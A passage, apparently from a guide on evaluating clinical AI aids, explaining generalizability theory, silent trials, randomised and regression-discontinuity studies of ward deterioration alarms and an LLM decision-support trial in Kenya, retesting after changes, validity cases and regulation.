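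A new screen or training course can have similar effects. Testers should therefore state which combination they tested, such as "nurses with at least three months' experience of version 3 on the current screen". Reporting results for new and experienced users separately is also useful, because an average over both may not be accurate for either group.

### Working out which differences matter most

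Testers can estimate how much each kind of change contributes to the uncertainty of a score by using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. This method divides the variation in scores among the conditions of measurement, called facets. Here the facets are the nurses, the charts and the versions of the alarm.

Suppose every nurse judges every chart with every version in the test, which is called a crossed design. Each decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance is 0.02 between nurses, 0.05 between charts and 0.01 between versions, and the remaining 0.15 covers chance and combinations of the three. The standard error of the average score is

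SE = √(0.02/nᵤ + 0.05/n_c + 0.01/nᵥ + 0.15/(nᵤ × n_c × nᵥ))

where nᵤ, n_c and nᵥ are the numbers of nurses (the users), charts and versions. With 40 nurses, 100 charts and one version, this is

SE = √(0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.01 + 0.00004) ≈ 0.105

Versions have the smallest variance of the four, but they account for about nine-tenths of the uncertainty because the test includes only one.

| Nurses | Charts | Versions | Standard error |
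|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 400 | 100 | 1 | 0.103 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.103 |
| 40 | 100 | 4 | 0.059 |

Recruiting ten times as many nurses barely reduces the standard error, while testing four versions nearly halves it. Testing four versions doesn't have to take four times as much work. If each version goes to 10 of the 40 nurses, the number of decisions stays at 4,000 and the standard error is still about 0.059.

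Whether the hospital needs several versions depends on what it claims. If the claim is only about version 3, differences between versions don't matter, and the standard error with 40 nurses and 100 charts falls to 0.032. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes the same point about essay marking. Holding the essay question fixed makes the scores look more reliable but limits conclusions about other questions. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) lists model versions among the conditions that testers could vary, although its own example uses only one.

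A vendor could therefore report a small standard error for the version it tested and leave buyers to assume that this error applies to the whole product line. Even the 0.059 is only the error in estimating the average over all versions. A new version would typically differ from that average by another 0.1, so the hospital would still need to retest after an update.

Testers need more than one version to estimate the variance between versions, and even four give only a very rough estimate. The method also treats versions as random draws from a stable population, but a vendor builds each one to improve on the last. It helps testers plan which facet to sample more widely, but it can't predict what a redesigned alarm will do.

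In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied generalizability theory to language models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five kinds of prompt. Among the five models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the kind of prompt. The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds of prompt. Repeating the same five kinds more often would have raised reliability little. A hospital that measures decision quality with only one kind of chart exercise could have the same problem without noticing.

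### Why rare failures need their own test

Much of the evidence psychologists use consists of correlations across many people or cases, and these correlations mostly reflect the ordinary cases. But in safety work, the few exceptions may matter most.

Suppose the ward alarm's ratings correlate at 0.90 with doctors' judgments of how ill patients are. If we then include patients, one in every 1,000, who are two standard deviations sicker than average but whom the alarm rates as two standard deviations healthier than average, the correlation falls only to 0.89.

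Rare failures may also have different causes from ordinary mistakes. A nurse's score on ordinary charts depends largely on clinical knowledge, but a disaster might begin with a network fault that leaves old readings on the screen. A nurse who is excellent at interpreting readings may be no better than other nurses at noticing that the screen stopped updating an hour ago.

The usual rules for choosing questions can make this worse. Psychologists often drop a question that everyone answers correctly, because it can't distinguish one person from another. Sühr and colleagues had to leave 18 of 60 personality questions out of their analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. But a safety test may need a case that every nurse ought to get right, such as a patient who is struggling to breathe while the alarm shows 1%.

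If all 300 nurses in a test respond correctly to that patient, the reliability coefficient for the case is undefined, because it is the variance in true scores divided by the total variance, and both are zero. A tester who required high reliability would throw out the result the hospital most hoped to see. It is better to report the number of nurses who missed the danger separately from the overall score. If 3 of the 300 missed it, the hospital can find out what those three saw on the screen.

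## Checking test results against real use and deciding how far to rely on them

A test score is partly a prediction of performance in real use. If nurses call a doctor in time for 80% of deteriorating patients in a simulator, the hospital expects something similar on the ward. Once the alarm is in use, the hospital can compare the two results to check the evaluation's criterion validity, but few developers report this comparison. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 14 such systems in use in hospitals. Researchers had analysed 12 of them on old records but had reported accuracy after installation for only one, so nobody can say how well the earlier scores generally predict the later ones.

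A single hospital can still check its own predictions if it writes them down first. For the ward alarm, these might be a sensitivity of 80%, 114 alerts per 1,000 patients and the share of alerts that nurses acted on in the simulator. If the alarm then produces 200 alerts per 1,000 patients on the ward, the patients or the data must differ from those in the test.

The hospital can also check whether the nurses who did well in the test do well on the ward, but this takes a long time. A nurse with 8 patients a shift meets only about 12 emergencies in 75 shifts. Suppose nurses' true rates of calling a doctor in time average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance adds an error of about 13 points to a rate calculated from 12 emergencies. Even if test scores correlated at 0.6 with the true rates, the hospital would observe a correlation of only about 0.36. After 300 shifts, with 48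 emergencies per nurse, it would observe about 0.50. A weak correlation in the first few months is therefore poor evidence against the test.

### Silent trials and cohort studies

A silent trial checks the predicted accuracy before the alarm can affect anyone. According to an April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke's health system compared its deterioration model's output with what happened to patients throughout 2024. It put the model into use in May 2025 and has since been extending it across its hospitals. A full year of validation catches seasonal changes that a month's trial would miss, and extending the model gradually limits the harm if something goes wrong.

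Once nurses can see the alarm, the hospital can measure whether patients do better. Suppose deaths on the wards with the alarm fall from 2.0% to 1.6% in the year after installation. The winter may have been milder, so the hospital needs wards without the alarm for comparison. If deaths there fell from 2.0% to 1.8%, the alarm accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of the improvement (0.4 minus 0.2). Researchers call this a difference-in-differences study. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian example. Verma and colleagues studied 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the introduction of an alarm called CHARTwatch, along with 8,470 admissions to other units that never had it. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alarm. That assumption fails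 if, for example, the hospital hired more doctors for the wards with the alarm that year.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, found a closer comparison at Stanford Hospital. The hospital's model, the Epic Deterioration Index, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, an alert prompts the nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert. In this regression discontinuity design, an abrupt change in outcomes at 65 is probably caused by the alert.

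At the threshold score of 65, the alert lowered the chance of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The hospital admitted 9,938 patients to the units during the study, but the estimate comes from the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. It applies to patients at the threshold, and a patient who scores 90 may benefit more or less. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval included zero. The estimated chance of death fell by 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so the effect on deaths is uncertain.

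Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the computer had calculated but not shown to staff. They found no clear change at 65, which supports the main result. The main result is also a reason not to judge an aid by its accuracy alone. In the hospital's earlier validation, only about 20% of alerts at this threshold were right, and they caught only about 20% of the events, which would have put off many buyers. But the hospital introduced the model together with the meeting and the checklist, and the study can't separate their effects, so another hospital that buys only the model may not get the same benefit.

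### Randomised trials in live care

Randomising wards removes most of the doubt about what caused a difference. The most encouraging result comes from a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that looks for patterns in nurses' records, such as how often and when they assess a patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomised 74 units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the risk of death fell by over 35%. It also reported that the average stay fell by more than half a day, but the researchers later corrected this to a stay about 4% shorter.

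An earlier worry about the ward alarm was that it might respond to how staff behave instead of how ill the patient is. CONCERN does this deliberately, and it may have helped because it showed the whole team what one nurse already suspected. An aid can therefore save lives even if it is doubtful as an independent detector of deterioration. However, if nurses check a patient less often because the score is low, the score could fall further, and a year-long trial might miss this.

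*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in ordinary primary care in Kenya. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model's advice, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

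The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the two groups. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the model and 401 to the control group. With or without the adjustment, the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one, at best about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

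The intermediate measurements are more informative. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated notes written with the model higher, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in diagnoses of high blood pressure. The notes may have improved more than the care, so a trial that measured only the notes would have appeared successful.

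The experts also examined 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians therefore often did not fully follow good advice, and a better model alone might not correct this.

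People can undermine randomisation without meaning to. In the Kenyan trial, a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the model. In a trial called CoMET, where only some beds had a screen showing patients' risk, staff tended to move the patients they thought sickest into those beds. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, rated the CoMET trial's risk of bias as high for this reason.

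Some hospitals are unwilling to leave half their wards without an alarm, but they can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the alarm and switches in random order until all of them have it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan such a trial across several South Korean hospitals. Some of these researchers work for VUNO, a company that develops medical AI. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the data with the alarm come from later months than the data without it, so researchers have to separate the alarm's effect from everything else that changed over time.

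### Why accurate aids often fail to improve outcomes

Many accurate aids have shown no clear benefit in trials. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* (van de Sande, Chung and colleagues, 2024) examined 64 randomised trials of AI decision support, of which 31 (48%) reported no significant improvement in their main outcome. The trials came from reviews published in 2021 and 2022, so few if any involved modern language models. Small trials can also miss a real benefit.

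Yin and colleagues reached a similar position on hospital alarms. They found 28 randomised trials of ward surveillance and could use six, with 13,716 observations, in their main analysis of deaths. The odds of death with predictive alerts were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could prevent many deaths or cause many. They rated their confidence in the estimate as very low. The estimate excludes the CONCERN trial because that trial also included intensive care units.

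The choice of outcome adds to the confusion, because studies have counted both fewer and more escalations as a success. At Stanford, success meant fewer escalations. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports as a success a non-randomised study in which, with alerts, escalation of care was 43% more likely and death was less likely. With CONCERN, transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% while deaths fell. A transfer can mean that a patient got worse or that staff acted in time. Hospitals should therefore decide before the trial which of these a change in transfers would indicate, and interpret it together with the change in deaths.

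Death is a clearer outcome, but it is rare. Simulations based on the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. Most hospitals will never run a trial that large, so they have to combine evidence about the steps between the aid's advice and the patient's outcome.

### How a useful alarm spoils its own score

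An effective alarm looks less accurate than it is, because when nurses act on a correct warning and prevent the emergency, the warning looks like a false alarm.

For every 1,000 patients, the ward alarm correctly flags 16 of the 20 who would need emergency care and wrongly flags 98 others. The table shows what the records would contain if nurses prevented some of those 16 emergencies:

| Emergencies prevented after a correct alert | Alerts recorded as right | Alerts recorded as false | Apparent sensitivity | Share of alerts apparently right |
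|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 98 | 80% | 14% |
| 8 | 8 | 106 | 67% | 7% |
| 12 | 4 | 110 | 50% | 4% |
| 16 | 0 | 114 | 0% | 0% |

The alarm is equally accurate in every row. If two hospitals installed it and the nurses at only one ignored it, that hospital would report higher sensitivity. If the vendor then retrains the alarm on these records, the new version will learn to treat the warning signs that nurses responded to as harmless.

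If *s* is the true sensitivity and *e* is the share of correctly flagged emergencies that nurses prevent, then

apparent sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (s(1 − e) + 1 − s)

A hospital that knows *e* can work backwards. Writing *a* for the apparent sensitivity,

s = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − e))

If nurses prevent half of the flagged emergencies, an apparent sensitivity of 67% corresponds to a true sensitivity of 80%. If the hospital knows only that nurses prevent between a quarter and three-quarters of them, the true sensitivity is between 73% and 89%.

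The most direct way to estimate *e* is to withhold some alerts at random. Among 10,000 patients the alarm would produce 1,140 alerts. Suppose the hospital hides a random 114 of them, and emergencies follow 14% of the hidden alerts but 7% of the visible ones. The visible alerts are then preventing about half the emergencies, and the 14% estimates how often the alarm is really right (with a standard error of about 3 points). Hiding alerts is defensible only while the hospital doesn't know whether they help, and only if nurses keep up their usual checks. The hospital could hide only alerts just above the threshold, where patients are least ill, but it would then learn only about those patients.

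Where withholding is unacceptable, a threshold comparison like Stanford's gives similar information without hiding anything. Records from the silent trial are unaffected by the problem, though they go out of date. Clinicians can also review charts up to the moment of the alert, without seeing what came later, and judge whether the patient was in danger. (Selective labels, where outcomes exist only for some patients, need separate corrections.)

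Counting treatment as an emergency overstates how often the alarm is right. If nurses gave fluids to 20 of the 98 patients whom the alarm wrongly flagged, those 20 alerts would count as correct, even though the alerts themselves had prompted the treatment. The share of correct alerts would then appear to be 32% (36 of 114) instead of 14% (16 of 114).

### When a change calls for a new test

Evidence about an aid is no longer reliable when something it depended on changes. In the version of the Kenyan system that clinics used in 2024, for example, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who reviewed 1,469 records found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, and that clinicians carried 67 of those into their final notes at least in part. Before the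 trial, the developers changed the system so that advice appeared automatically as the clinician typed. More clinicians would then see advice they had not requested, so they might adopt harmful recommendations at a different rate.

Buyers can also overlook changes to a language model, since a vendor can alter the product by rewriting its hidden instructions while keeping the model's name. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that two established standards for clinical prediction models assume fixed inputs and outputs, whereas a language model's answers depend on the prompt, the surrounding text and settings such as randomness.

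A full trial after every change would be wasteful. The hospital can ask which part of its evidence the change affects and repeat that part:

| Change to the ward alarm | Evidence that no longer holds | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, and how nurses respond to its mistakes | Rerun stored cases, run it silently, then give nurses cases on which the versions disagree |
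| Different alert threshold | Number of alerts, sensitivity, nurses' patience | Recalculate from silent records, then watch response rates |
| New screen | Joint performance | Test with nurses; the accuracy figures stand |
| Children's ward | Nearly everything | Start again with a silent trial on that ward |
| More agency nurses | Joint performance | A drill with agency staff |
| Fewer routine rounds | Any conclusion that assumed normal rounds | A new claim and a new trial |

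The change in the last row is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same while people rely on it more. Slow changes are also hard to notice because they don't happen on any particular day. The hospital can decide in advance when to retest, for example if the number of alerts rises or falls by a quarter or if nurses act on fewer than 70% of them.

Developers often respond to a bad test result by fixing the failures and running the test again. Passing the second time shows that the fixes work on those cases, but the failures were only a sample of what was wrong. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an idea of what remains. If testers run random cases and count the faults that turned up exactly once, then

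chance that the next case reveals a new fault ≈ faults seen once / cases tested

Suppose 1,000 random cases reveal 12 different faults, 7 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next patient's case will reveal a thirteenth fault is about 7 in 1,000. Fixing all 12 doesn't change that chance, and a careless fix may raise it. To claim that the revised aid is safe, developers need to test it on cases they didn't use when repairing it. The cases that exposed the original faults are still worth keeping, to check that later versions don't bring those faults back.

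### Joining the evidence into an argument

By this stage, the hospital may have a vendor's accuracy study, a silent trial, a simulator test and some months of use. None of them alone supports relying on the alarm, so somebody has to explain how they fit together. Michael Kane, who works on educational testing, proposed treating validation as exactly this kind of argument. The tester lists every inference between the raw score and the decision, and then examines each. For the ward alarm, the inferences might run as follows:

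1. The reference answers were sound, so the alarm really flagged 80% of the emergencies in the test.
2. It will flag about 80% of future emergencies on these wards.
3. Nurses will act on the alerts in time.
4. Earlier help will prevent harm.
5. The benefit outweighs the cost of the false alerts, so the hospital should use the alarm.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's warning that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". It adds that evidence about AI usually comes from separate studies by different people, so the links may not form a chain. For example, a vendor may have tested version 2 against transfers to intensive care, while a university tested whether nurses respond to version 3. Both studies could be excellent and still not show that either version both predicts transfers and gets a response from nurses.

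Two findings about the same group of patients may still not combine into a valid conclusion. Suppose the alarm flags 80% of deteriorating patients, and early treatment saves a quarter of deteriorating patients. The patients the alarm flags may be mostly those whom early treatment can't save. The practical remedy is to list the patients, users, version of the aid and outcome for each study and compare them item by item.

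Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways use a similar document, a safety assurance case. It divides the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use into smaller claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. In one of its examples, an AI system helps review bids for contracts, a task with no correct answer. The test uses 200 synthetic bids to check whether the AI agrees with human reviewers about as well as they agree with one another. Agreement at that level doesn't rule out a mistake that the reviewers share.

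The Validity Case that Mukundan and colleagues propose is most useful for deciding what to permit. For each claim, the institution sets out what the claim means, what supports it, what could undermine it and why the evidence applies locally. It also names who answers complaints, which changes require a new test and who can suspend use. The vendor supplies evidence about the product, but the hospital has to justify using it on its own wards. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

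- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must rewrite or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak. The institution must gather more, narrow the use or not rely on the claim.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may allow only that use, with monitoring.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption has failed. The institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

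Suppose the hospital has run the alarm silently on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom had emergencies, and has then tried it for three months with night nurses. Its Validity Case might come down to this:

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 predicts emergency calls on the general wards | Silent trial: it flagged 160 of 200 (80%, interval about 74% to 86%) | One hospital, one winter | Show the percentage on these wards |
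| A low percentage means that the patient is safe | None; the alarm missed 40 of the 200 | Patients whom nobody worried about have few readings | None; remove the green "low risk" label |
| Nurses call a doctor in time more often with the alarm | Trial: 6 points more often (interval 1 to 11) | Agency staff; the effect of months of false alerts | Use it alongside normal rounds, and retest after six months |
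| Nurses can make fewer rounds | None | No trial has removed any rounds | None |
| The alarm reduces deaths | CONCERN did, but it is a different aid | Far too few patients | Leave it out of publicity and the budget |

The table includes the green label because claims can be implicit. Mukundan and colleagues treat anything conveyed by a screen or a work routine as a claim. They want restrictions built into both, because nurses are unlikely to see a limit that appears only in the technical manual. They also reject averaging the findings into one score, because the finding in the first row could mask the one in the second.

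A neatly completed table can still create false confidence, because the people who fill it in usually want to use the product. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and that a completed template guarantees nothing. Having someone outside the purchasing team try to refute each row would help.

### What the rules require

Official frameworks already contain many of these ideas. In the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), item MEASURE 2.5 covers demonstrating that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. As Mukundan and colleagues explain, the accompanying guidance distinguishes construct, internal and external validity and warns about poor proxies. It recommends writing down assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people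 use a system outside the conditions in which its developers validated it.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and data, including assumptions about what the data measure. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements take effect in stages, so a hospital has to check which ones already apply to its supplier.

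The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so that the developer can make those changes without a new application. Approving such a plan is close to deciding in advance which changes need which tests. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that the software is meant to let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

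Rules like these can be criticized for calling for human oversight without clearly requiring anyone to test it. The AI Act requires designs that people can oversee effectively, and its testing duty arguably extends to that requirement, but it doesn't specify a trial that measures how often users notice the system's errors. A supplier could cite an override button and a paragraph in the manual as evidence of compliance. The American exemption similarly depends on whether a professional could review the reasoning, not on whether busy staff actually do. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians had full authority to reject the advice, but more than half of the harmful recommendations still reached the final notes.

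The American nuclear regulator's criteria come closest to filling this gap, because they require the hardware, software and crew to be evaluated together and put the burden of proof on the designer. A hospital can write a similar condition into its purchase contract. Before the alarm is put into use, nurses from the hospital's own rota would work through cases in which the percentage it shows is badly wrong, as in Joint Activity Testing. The contract would state how many of those mistakes the nurses have to catch.
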